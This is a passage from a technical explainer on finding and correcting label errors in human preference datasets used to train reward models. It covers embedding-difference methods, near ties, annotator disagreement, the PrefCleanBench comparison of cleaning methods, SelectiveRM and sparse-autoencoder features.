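The simplest way to embed a pair is to join the two responses into a single text and embed that. Suppose two annotators compare the same two responses, a refusal and a set of instructions, but see them in opposite orders. If both prefer the refusal, one label is "first" and the other is "second", although the joined texts contain the same words and will probably have similar embeddings. A neighbour method could flag either label as an error, even though the annotators agree.

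Embedding the responses separately and concatenating the two vectors does not help much. If $a$ and $b$ have the same length, the cosine similarity between $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ equals the similarity between $a$ and $b$. So if two answers about locks have a similarity of 0.8, the pair and its reversal also have a similarity of 0.8, even though their labels must be opposite.

Subtraction solves this problem. Write $\phi(x,y)$ for the embedding of a prompt $x$ with a response $y$, and let

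$$d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2).$$

Swapping the responses changes the vector $d$ to $-d$ and switches the label between "first" and "second". The similarity between the original pair and the swapped pair is −1, the lowest possible.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) connects this vector to reward models. The last step of a typical reward model multiplies the embedding by a list of weights $w$, so that $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$. The score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula is then $w \cdot d$, and a preference is a direction in the embedding space. If every vector is the chosen response minus the rejected one, a mislabelled pair's vector points the opposite way from those of similar pairs. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses the same kind of difference to study choices between films, wines, chatbot responses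 and answers to moral dilemmas.

Subtraction also removes the topic component that caused trouble for single texts. In the earlier example, a refusal about locks had the embedding (3, 0, −1) and instructions about locks had (3, 0, 1). The refusal minus the instructions is (0, 0, −2). For poisons, the difference is (0, 3, −1) − (0, 3, 1), which is also (0, 0, −2). A preference for refusing is therefore represented by the same vector in both pairs.

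Real preferences do not all lie along one direction, however. Luo and colleagues computed chosen-minus-rejected vectors for 550,000 pairs and extracted their main directions of variation. With embeddings from a small reward model, one direction predicted the preferred response in 96% of a set of comparisons about humour, while a conventional reward model trained on the same pairs was right in 69%. The 96% is the best result from 100 directions on a few hundred comparisons at most, so chance probably inflated it, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a figure that high. A pair whose vector points against most others may therefore come from someone who values humour more than the other annotators do.

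### Why the prompt has to count

A refusal should win only when the request is dangerous. Suppose a user asks for a lentil soup recipe, and one chatbot refuses while another gives the recipe. The topic numbers cancel as they did for locks and poisons, so the refusal minus the recipe is again (0, 0, −2), but the correct label is now the opposite. If most of the nearby pairs are about dangerous requests, a neighbour vote will wrongly flag a label that prefers the recipe.

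Real annotators show both tendencies. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) described how responses differed in seven preference datasets and measured how each difference affected a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. In Anthropic's data, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered that chance by 14 percentage points, as did expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 points.

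Including the prompt in each embedding before subtracting may not be enough. If each embedding is roughly the sum of a prompt part and a response part, subtracting cancels the prompt part. The only information about the prompt left in the difference is then whatever the model encodes about how each response relates to it.

Movva and colleagues found that embeddings of the prompt and response together predicted preferences no better than embeddings of the response alone. They suggest that responses often reveal what the user asked for, as when an answer begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". A refusal that names the crime could also reveal the request, but "I can't help with that" fits any request. They also measured average accuracy across many kinds of preference, which could hide failures on refusals.

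One way to make the prompt count is to multiply two similarities:

$$\text{similarity of pairs} = \cos(\text{prompt}, \text{prompt}') \times \cos(d, d').$$

In the first section's example, "How do I pick a lock?" had a similarity of 0.96 to a question about opening a lock without the key and 0 to the soup question. If each pair contains a refusal and a compliant answer in the same order, and the difference vectors are the same, the similarity is now 0.96 between the two lock pairs and 0 between a lock pair and the soup pair. Reversing the order of the responses in one pair still changes the sign of the similarity.

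Simply attaching the prompt's vector to $d$ would be riskier, because it can make pairs with opposite labels close neighbours again. For example, if the prompt's vector has length 2 and $d$ has length 1, a pair and its reversal have a similarity of (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6.

Neither formula solves the problem that prompts on the same topic can have similar embeddings even when they call for different responses. For example, a question about opening one's own front door and a question about opening a neighbour's may have very similar embeddings, but refusing is appropriate only for the second.

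### Near ties

People sincerely disagree about some pairs, even when the embedding is perfect. If a reward model scores one response 0.405 higher than the other, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that 60% of people will choose it. Suppose 100 people each label one of 100 almost identical pairs with this score gap. About 40 labels will oppose the majority, although nobody made a mistake, and HOC's simplest formula would give an error rate of 40%.

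Flipping the 40 labels would change what a reward model learns. With the original labels, the best fit is a reward gap of 0.405. After flipping, all 100 labels favour the same response, and training keeps increasing the gap because a larger one always fits better. The model therefore ends up predicting an overwhelming preference when the population has only a slight one.

Real mistakes are also hardest to find in near ties. The table assumes that 5% of annotators click the wrong response, whichever one they prefer:

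| Score gap | People who prefer the majority's choice | Labels that oppose the majority | Share of those labels that are misclicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 60% | 41% | 7% |
| 1 | 73% | 29% | 13% |
| 2 | 88% | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% | 51% |

A method that flagged every label that disagreed with the majority would have a precision of 51% on the clearest pairs here and 7% on the near ties. It would also miss some misclicks, because someone who holds the minority view and clicks the wrong response produces a label that matches the majority.

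The Bradley–Terry formula describes Anthropic's data fairly well. Bai and colleagues compared the score gaps of their reward models with how often people had preferred the higher-scoring response. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that people preferred the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than the gap implied.

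Bai and colleagues left out the comparisons in which workers expressed the weakest preference, but that does not remove this kind of near tie. Out of a hundred people, sixty can strongly prefer one response and forty can just as strongly prefer the other.

### Six sources of unreliability

Finding out how much of the disagreement in Anthropic's data comes from mistakes requires reading the pairs. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) read 160 of them for *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, an earlier version of the study that classed the board-game choice as a mistake.

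They first scored the pairs with eight highly ranked reward models and counted how many agreed with each label:

| Reward models that agree with the label | Harmlessness pairs | Helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| 1 to 3 | 30.9% | 14.2% |
| 4 to 7 | 38.7% | 36.6% |
| All 8 | 22.3% | 42.4% |

If the harmlessness labels were random, all eight models would disagree with a label about as often as they all agreed with it. Unanimous agreement was almost three times as common as unanimous disagreement, which is further evidence that the labels contain information when read as comparisons.

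Yeh and colleagues then drew 40 pairs from each of the four groups, half of them from the harmlessness data. Three members of their laboratory labelled every pair and explained their choices, giving 480 annotations. Unlike Anthropic's workers, they could answer "both are good" or "both are bad". Yeh and colleagues report in a later version of the study that the majority preferred the rejected response in 25% of the sample and called both responses bad in another 25%. The proportion of suspicious pairs is far higher in the sample than in the full collection, so these percentages do not apply to the full collection.

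From the explanations, they identified six sources of unreliability:

- *Mistakes.* A user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response advises asking the dog, and the rejected one suggests a bed and toys.
- *Subjective questions.* One response recommends shopping on a trip and the other a zoo.
- *Different criteria.* One response answers directly and the other asks a follow-up question, and people differ over which is more helpful.
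- *Different thresholds.* People see the same flaw in a response but disagree about how serious it is.
- *Harmful advice in both responses.* Both explain how to cheat in an exam, for example.
- *False or irrelevant content in both responses.* Neither deals properly with the request.

The table shows how often each source occurred in three kinds of unreliable pair:

| Source | All eight models and the new annotators oppose the label | Both responses are bad | The new annotators disagree with each other |
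|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Subjective questions | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The percentages in the first column are consistent with a total of 33 pairs, 21 of which contained plain mistakes. Yeh and colleagues had drawn 40 pairs whose labels all eight models opposed, so only about half were plain mistakes. Flipping every label that all eight reward models oppose would therefore correct many errors, but it would also reverse many labels where the disagreement has another possible explanation.

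"Mistake" is a looser category here than label error, because nobody asked the original workers about their choices. The later version also counts a pair as a mistake when the new annotators gave no explanation, on the grounds that they usually omitted one when the mistake was obvious.

Subjective questions, criteria or thresholds accounted for 94% of the disagreements among the new annotators. Much of this disagreement is valid, and reversing the label would only replace one defensible answer with another. Reversing the label also doesn't help when both responses are equally harmful, because neither should be preferred. Yeh and colleagues recommend letting annotators mark such pairs as "both are bad" so that developers can remove them.

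### Coarse and fine embeddings

A reward model can fail even when each annotator has a clear and consistent view. Suppose a user has lost the key to a flat, and three chatbots respond with a brief *refusal*, a long *guide* to finding a locksmith, and a one-line *tip* to call one. Three annotators rank them:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal | Guide | Tip |
| 2 | Guide | Tip | Refusal |
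| 3 | Tip | Refusal | Guide |

Two of the three prefer the refusal to the guide, two prefer the guide to the tip, and two prefer the tip to the refusal. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, because the gaps between scores around a cycle always add up to zero. A two-thirds majority requires a gap of log 2, or 0.69, so these three gaps would have to add up to 2.08.

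*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle like this to show how the embedding affects what a reward model can learn. An embedding that records only whether a response is short cannot distinguish the refusal from the tip. One beats the guide two to one and the other loses to it two to one, so together they appear to tie with it. This removes the cycle, but it also removes all three majority preferences. An embedding that also records whether the response offers help separates all three responses and makes the cycle visible.

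They divide a reward model's avoidable loss into two corresponding parts:

$$\text{avoidable loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar{p}\,\|\,\tilde{p})\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde{p}\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response, averaged over annotators, and $\tilde{p}$ is the average of $\bar{p}$ over all pairs with the same embedding. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another. The embedding loss comes from merging different responses, and the agreement cost comes from forcing preferences into a single set of scores.

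In the locksmith example, the best fit under either embedding gives all three responses equal scores and has an avoidable loss of 0.057 per comparison. That loss is entirely embedding loss with the coarse embedding and entirely agreement cost with the fine one.

Dong and colleagues also tested the division on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot dialogues. As they increased the number of dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. They conclude that the richest embedding is not always the best, but the division alone does not establish this. A model with a finer embedding can reproduce any scores that a coarser one allows, so its total loss cannot be higher if it fits the data as well as possible. A minimum at an intermediate number of dimensions must therefore come from limits on the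 scores or on how well the model is fitted.

Both kinds of embedding cause problems for finding label errors. The coarse embedding gives "refusal minus guide" and "tip minus guide" the same vector, so a neighbour vote mixes two comparisons with opposite majorities. With the fine embedding, any ranking of the three responses by reward score contradicts at least one majority. A method that ranks the refusal above the guide and the guide above the tip will flag the two annotators who prefer the tip to the refusal.

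A neighbour vote on difference vectors does not require the preferences to fit a single ranking. With a fine-grained embedding and enough similar comparisons, it can accept all three majority preferences, but it will still flag one sincere label from each of the three annotators.

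## Thirteen ways of cleaning preference data compared

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares thirteen ways of finding bad preference pairs in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. None of them uses nearest neighbours or clusters in embedding space, so the benchmark shows which simpler methods a neighbour or cluster method would have to beat.

The benchmark contains eight ways of choosing suspect pairs. Five come in two versions, one that removes the pairs and one that flips their labels. The other three only remove pairs.

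### How the methods choose pairs

*A language model as judge.* GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scores each response in a pair from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and detail. The method flags the pair if the rejected response gets the higher score. Judging all of Anthropic's pairs costs about $350.

A language model judge's disagreement with a human label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language model's choices matched 68% of the human labels in data from Arena, where the public compares chatbots. On other data, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed with each other about 63% of the time, so a second person might disagree with a label about as often as the model does.

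*The score gap.* This method uses only the dataset's own labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's pairs, shuffled differently for each model. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the models. A pair in which the chosen response refused to reveal a singer's home address had a gap of 9.16. A pair whose responses were nearly identical questions about the user's running plans had a gap of 0.003. The gap was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

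On validation data, GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the labels in the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54% in pairs with gaps near zero, and 16% in the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps. GPT-4 would therefore usually reverse the labels of pairs with the most negative gaps, but a method that flags a quarter of the data will also flag many near ties.

Wang and colleagues also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on either of the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing on the validation labels, and flipping those training labels improved the models. They take this as confirmation that the labels were wrong, but a consistent minority would produce the same result. If a fifth of workers sincerely preferred blunt answers and the rest preferred gentle ones, a model trained on the minority's choices would get most validation labels wrong, and flipping those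 choices would fix the problem.

Yeh and Li use eight reward models and flag a fixed percentage of pairs, those with the lowest score gaps. Of the thirteen methods, the two based on the score gap are the most similar to a neighbour vote, because they also use patterns in the rest of the dataset to judge each label.

*A committee of outside reward models.* Yeh and colleagues introduced this method with the eight reward models they used to sort Anthropic's pairs. The benchmark uses six high-ranking public models. One rule flags a pair only if all six prefer the rejected response, and the other flags it if at least four do.

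*Rules about prompts and text.* Two methods use a language model to tag the topics and intentions in each prompt. One uses the number of tags as a measure of complexity and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags. The other keeps 6,000 prompts with varied tags. Neither method uses the preference label.

The remaining rules measure how much a prompt helps a language model predict a response. They use perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

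$$\text{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{\text{perplexity of } y \text{ given } x}{\text{perplexity of } y \text{ alone}}.$$

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is a response's perplexity after the prompt divided by its perplexity alone. A response with a perplexity of 12 alone and 6 after the prompt has an IFD of 0.5. A value above 1 means that the prompt made the response harder to predict. One method removes pairs whose chosen response has either an IFD above 1 or one of the lowest IFDs. Another subtracts the rejected response's IFD from the chosen one's and removes or flips the pairs with the lowest differences.

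### The test and its results

Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs together (160,800 training pairs), UltraFeedback (54,825), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996) and HelpSteer2 (8,677). GPT-4 supplied the scores behind UltraFeedback's labels, while people took part in labelling the others. On each version of each dataset, they first trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses and then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO minimises the familiar loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, but with

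$$\Delta = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the chatbot gives a response, $\pi_0$ is the same probability before DPO, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and $\beta$ is a constant, 0.1 in the benchmark. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, so a reversed label trains the chatbot to favour the worse response.

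A separate reward model then scored the trained chatbots' responses. The table shows the average reward, which is comparable only within a column.

| Method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Language-model judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Language-model judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
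| Score gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Score gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Most varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
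| IFD, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| IFD difference, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| IFD difference, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee rejected gave the highest reward on every dataset. Removing pairs by score gap raised the reward by 0.33 on Anthropic's data, 0.16 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.03 on HelpSteer2, but lowered it by 0.22 on UltraFeedback. If neighbour votes give similar results, they may not outperform a committee that uses information from outside the dataset.

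The committee may have had an advantage in this test, though. It removes pairs that reward models rate poorly, and another reward model then scores the result. If public reward models share a bias toward certain kinds of answer, the score will reflect that bias too. Two other reward models mostly confirmed the committee's lead, but one of them uses the same design as a member of the committee.

As a partly independent check, Yeh and Li had GPT-4o compare responses from chatbots trained on cleaned and uncleaned data. They used 200 test prompts, showed each pair of responses in both orders, and reported how often the cleaned-data chatbot won or tied. Removal by committee majority had the highest rate only on HelpSteer2 (75%). Keeping the most complex prompts came first on Anthropic's data (76%, against 70.5% for the committee) and on PKU-SafeRLHF (78%, against 77%). With 200 prompts, each figure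 has a margin of error of about six or seven points, so these methods are hard to rank.

The win-tie rate also overstates the benefit of cleaning because it counts ties as wins. If a fifth of comparisons are ties, two equally good chatbots each win or tie 60% of the time. On UltraFeedback, all thirteen methods had win-tie rates of at least 58%, but ten of them lowered the average reward.

### How much to remove

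The score-gap and IFD methods require the user to choose what percentage of pairs to remove or flip. Yeh and Li tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result for each dataset, which gave these methods four attempts, compared with one for the others. The best percentage differed between datasets. For the IFD-difference method, for example, it was 10% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 40% on UltraFeedback, both with removal. Someone cleaning a new dataset would not know in advance which percentage works best.

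The full results also give a sense of how noisy the scores are:

| Removal by score gap | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.14 | 5.93 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| UltraFeedback | 3.99 | 3.89 | 3.84 | 3.73 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.00 | 6.48 | 5.88 | 5.87 |
| HelpSteer2 | 5.66 | 6.53 | 6.40 | 6.54 |

Yeh and Li conclude that the best rate is between 20% and 30%, close to the quarter of Anthropic's pairs that have negative gaps. But on Anthropic's data the reward fell, rose and fell again as the rate increased, and these swings were as large as the method's total gain. They don't report repeated training runs, which would show how much of this variation is chance.

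### Removing and flipping

Removal gave a higher average reward than flipping in 16 of the 20 cases where the benchmark tried both on the same kind of flag. Flipping beat no cleaning in only three of the 20, one of them by 0.005 points.

Much of this follows from the precision of the flags. Removing a correct label wastes it, while flipping it creates an error. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a method flags 100:

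| Precision of the flags | Labels wrong after removal | Labels wrong after flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18.9% | 24.0% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| 70% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| 90% | 12.2% | 12.0% |

Flipping flagged labels leaves a smaller share of wrong labels than deleting them only if the share of flags that are false alarms is lower than the error rate among the unflagged labels. In this example, that requires a precision of nearly 90%. Human readers of pairs from Anthropic's data found clear mistakes in only about half of the pairs where all eight reward models contradicted the label.

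Flipping a label also assumes that one response is better than the other. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee majority had flagged and 50 that it had not. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses were often generic or made up, so training on either label would not have improved the chatbot much. Some of the other flagged labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

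The training procedure adds to the damage. Before DPO, the chatbot learns to imitate the chosen responses, so a flipped label makes it imitate the response that the annotator rejected. DPO then trains it further to favor that response.

These reasons seem to explain the benchmark's most striking result. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average reward was 6.32 without cleaning. Removing the pairs that the committee majority rejected raised it to 8.48, while flipping them lowered it to 3.18. But removing only the pairs that the committee unanimously rejected also lowered the reward, to 3.27, even though removal cannot create wrong labels.

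The three removal results are hard to reconcile. Adding back the pairs that four or five of the six models rejected lowers the reward from 8.48 to 3.27. Then adding back the pairs that all six rejected, supposedly the worst in the dataset, raises it to 6.32. Training may be unstable on this dataset, with small changes in the data causing the chatbot to answer dangerous questions in a different way. GPT-4o also rated the three low-scoring chatbots much more favorably than the reward model did, with win-tie rates of 53% to 56%. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much flipping labels contributed to the low scores.

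Flipping labels sometimes helped on Anthropic's data. Flipping the labels that contradicted the committee's unanimous vote gave a reward of 6.84, against 6.28 for removing those pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on Anthropic's pairs and flipping the 25% of labels that contradicted its scores. A chatbot trained with DPO on the flipped labels improved more than one trained on the originals. That procedure closely resembles flipping by score gap, which lowered the reward from 6.00 to 5.25 in PrefCleanBench, so the outcome evidently depends on details of the training and the test.

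A mixed treatment may be more sensible than either rule. Yeh and colleagues proposed flipping labels that disagree with all eight models, because these are often mistakes. They also proposed removing harmlessness pairs whose label agrees with only one to three models, because both responses in these pairs are often bad. They kept everything else, including pairs on which people differ for subjective reasons. A chatbot trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons on 100 prompts against one trained on the original data.

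Another method is to soften suspect labels. Wang and colleagues trained reward models as if each suspect label had a probability $\alpha$ of being wrong. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded choice a 90% probability, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. Widening the gap further raises the loss, whereas with an ordinary label it would keep lowering it.

### Better chatbots without finding errors

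The two tag-based methods choose prompts without using the preference labels. On Anthropic's data they reached average rewards of 6.72 and 6.77, compared with 6.11 for removal by the language-model judge and 6.33 for removal by score gap. An improvement in the chatbot after cleaning is therefore not proof that the cleaning found label errors.

Choosing by prompt could still remove errors indirectly. If annotators make more mistakes on vague prompts, keeping detailed prompts will lower the error rate. In the HelpSteer2 pairs that Yeh and Li read, poor prompts seemed to go with unreliable labels, although in many of those pairs neither label was clearly wrong.

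The amount of training is another explanation. Keeping 6,000 of Anthropic's prompts leaves about 4% of the original data, if each prompt has one pair. All the chatbots went through their data once, so the one trained on the reduced set took about one twenty-seventh as many steps as one trained on the full set. Anthropic collected its responses from models built by 2022, and Llama3-8B may write worse answers the longer it learns to imitate them. If so, any method that removes much of such a dataset could appear to work.

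Removing the same number of pairs at random would test this explanation directly, but PrefCleanBench doesn't include that comparison. The SAFER paper compares its method, which is based on features inside reward models, with random removal. PrefCleanBench would need a separate random control for each method, because the methods remove very different amounts of data.

Even if a method clearly beat random removal, that would not show what kind of data it had removed. It might have removed wrong labels, dull prompts, pairs of bad responses, or sincere choices that the final judge disagrees with. The only way to tell is to read the removed pairs and, ideally, ask the people who labelled them. Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark cannot measure how many errors a method misses or how many correct labels it flags. They also warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

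### Other chatbots and training algorithms

Yeh and Li repeated the test for two methods, removing data by committee majority and keeping the most complex prompts. The table shows how often each method raised the average reward above that of an uncleaned dataset.

| Setting | Committee majority, remove | Most complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Four other base models, trained with DPO | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
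| Llama3-8B with seven other training algorithms | 26 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

With four other base models, the committee improved every model on both Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, but succeeded in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. It also failed twice with other algorithms. One of these failures was large, with the reward on HelpSteer2 falling from 6.92 to 4.31 under an algorithm called CPO.

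The prompt-based method was less reliable across models, which is some evidence that the committee does more than shrink the dataset. But across seven more algorithms, a method that ignores the preference labels still improved the result nearly four times out of five.

### Studies from 2026

No work published in 2026 has clearly added neighbour or cluster methods to a comparison like PrefCleanBench. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) includes HOC among its baselines, but tests them on data with deliberately flipped labels. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes a filter that scales each pair's chosen-minus-rejected vector to length 1 and keeps the pairs that best align with the dominant direction. The filter prepares data for auditing language-model judges, and the study does not compare it with other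 ways of cleaning a preference dataset. Because it relies on a single direction, the filter could also discard correctly labelled pairs where the right choice depends on the prompt, as it does with refusals.

Other methods select or weight pairs without using distances between embeddings. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language* (2026) reports that selecting pairs by their estimated influence on the model during training gave better results with less data across several model families.

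Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable each annotator is and give more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. A pair's weight never falls below half the maximum, so an evenly split pair still counts. However, they drop pairs their model classifies as ties. The approach requires several labels per pair, which Anthropic's data lack.

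Weighting may help little when the reliability signals are poor. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tested more than ten such signals, including annotators' English proficiency and the agreement of language-model judges, on six preference datasets. On four datasets, even the best signal changed the prediction loss by no more than 0.0002. On the other two, weighting made predictions worse.

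## Cleaning with features from inside reward models and embedding models

The committee methods in PrefCleanBench use only a reward model's final score. Before producing that score, a reward model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, which can serve as an embedding. SelectiveRM, a training method from 2026, uses distances between such embeddings to set suspect labels aside. Two other studies break embeddings into features that people can name, such as "refuses the user's request", and use them to choose which pairs to remove or flip.

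### Matching labels to predictions

SelectiveRM is based on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving things at the lowest total cost. Suppose four bakeries each have one batch of bread, four shops each need one, and we know the cost of every possible delivery. The optimal plan matches bakeries to shops so that the total delivery cost is as low as possible. *Partial* optimal transport requires only some of the batches to arrive, so the plan can skip the expensive deliveries.

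*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, the paper that introduces SelectiveRM, puts recorded labels in the place of the bread and a model's predictions in the place of the shops. The method works on single responses labelled good or bad, not on preference pairs. Matching the label of item $i$ with the prediction for item $j$ costs

$$C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat{r}_j).$$

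Here $z$ is an item's embedding, $r_i$ is the recorded label of item $i$, $\hat{r}_j$ is the predicted probability that item $j$ is "good", and $\ell$ is the log loss. The embeddings come from an existing reward model whose weights stay fixed, and a small network on top of it learns to predict the labels. A match gets a small penalty if the two items are similar and the recorded label of item $i$ agrees with the prediction for item $j$.

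Suppose A, B and C are nearly identical responses, and D is about something else, at a squared distance of 4 from the others:

| Item | Recorded label | Predicted probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| A | good | 90% |
| B | good | 90% |
| C | bad | 90% |
| D | bad | 10% |

The penalty for matching C's label with the prediction for C is 2.3, and the penalty for matching it with the prediction for D is 4.1. For each of the other labels, the penalty for a match with its own item's prediction is only 0.1. If the plan has to match three of the four labels, it leaves out C's. Without the distances, the penalty for matching C's label with D's prediction would be 0.1, and the plan could equally well leave out D's label.

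SelectiveRM solves this problem again for every batch of training data and trains only on the matched labels, so a label it leaves out in one step can return later. The user chooses what share of labels to match. In the experiments, this share was one minus the error rate estimated by Cleanlab, a software package that implements confident learning.

The paper also proves an upper limit on the network's error against the true labels, assuming that similar items have similar true scores, which is clusterability applied to scores. The limit covers only the labels the plan keeps, so a model could satisfy it while ignoring a group of annotators whose labels the plan leaves out. The proof also requires a symmetric and bounded loss, and log loss is neither.

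### Results on flipped labels

These tests of SelectiveRM used artificial label errors. The experimenters took ratings from HelpSteer (the predecessor of HelpSteer2), UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, divided them into high and low, and flipped 20% of the training labels in each class. They left the test labels unchanged. The table shows how much of the variation in the test labels each method's predictions explained.

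| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.7% | 39.5% | 64.2% |
| HOC | 13.8% | 41.8% | 68.3% |
| ILDE, the best of 15 rivals | 27.5% | 45.6% | 75.2% |
| SelectiveRM without distances | 27.9% | 45.0% | 75.1% |
| SelectiveRM | 30.8% | 46.1% | 77.2% |

SelectiveRM came first on all three datasets, although its lead on UltraFeedback was half a point and the paper reports no repeated runs. It kept about 85% of its gain over uncorrected training without the distances, so the geometry of the embeddings contributed little. Small batches may be one reason. The method worked best with batches of about 512 responses, less than half a percent of PKU-SafeRLHF, and the closest item in such a batch may not be very similar.

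The strong result without distances is also hard to explain, because the loss in that version doesn't link each label to its own item. A network that gave high predictions to the right number of responses, but to the wrong ones, would have the same loss as a perfect network. The experimenters may therefore have run a different version from the one they describe.

The paper argues that real errors depend on content and are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, but it describes its planted errors only by a flip rate for each class. If those flips were random, they would be easier to detect than errors that depend on content. SelectiveRM would also tend to set aside sincere minority judgments, but the experiment can't show how often, because it counts every original label as correct.

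The experimenters chose these three datasets partly because Cleanlab estimated that only 1% to 6% of their labels were wrong, compared with 39% of Anthropic's. But they counted 321,600 items in Anthropic's data, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they had evidently split the pairs into single responses. Splitting pairs this way inflates the estimate, as it did in Docta's audit.

The researchers also used the reward models to train two chatbots and had another language model judge the chatbots' answers to adversarial prompts. The share of safe answers was 1 to 5 percentage points higher with SelectiveRM than with uncorrected training.

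### Splitting activations into features

A distance between embeddings does not reveal in what respect two items differ. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that tries to recover this information. It takes a vector $x$ of a model's activations, the intermediate numbers computed at one point in a text, and transforms it twice:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

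The first step computes a long list of features $z$ and sets all but the $K$ largest to zero. The second step rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, one for each remaining feature. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the vector $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible.

Only a few features can be active at once, so each tends to represent something specific that recurs across texts. People can often identify it by reading the texts where the feature is strongest. In the earlier example, a refusal about locks had the embedding (3, 0, −1). Ideally, a sparse autoencoder would represent it as three units of "locks" and one unit of "refusal", even if the model had spread both across all the numbers in the embedding.

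In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied this technique to reward models. They first trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, on activations from three quarters of the way through the reward model. They trained it first on general web text and then on the preference data, using only the activations at the end of each sentence.

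To find the features related to safety, they added up each feature's activation over all chosen responses ($h_i^+$) and over all rejected ones ($h_i^-$) and computed

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

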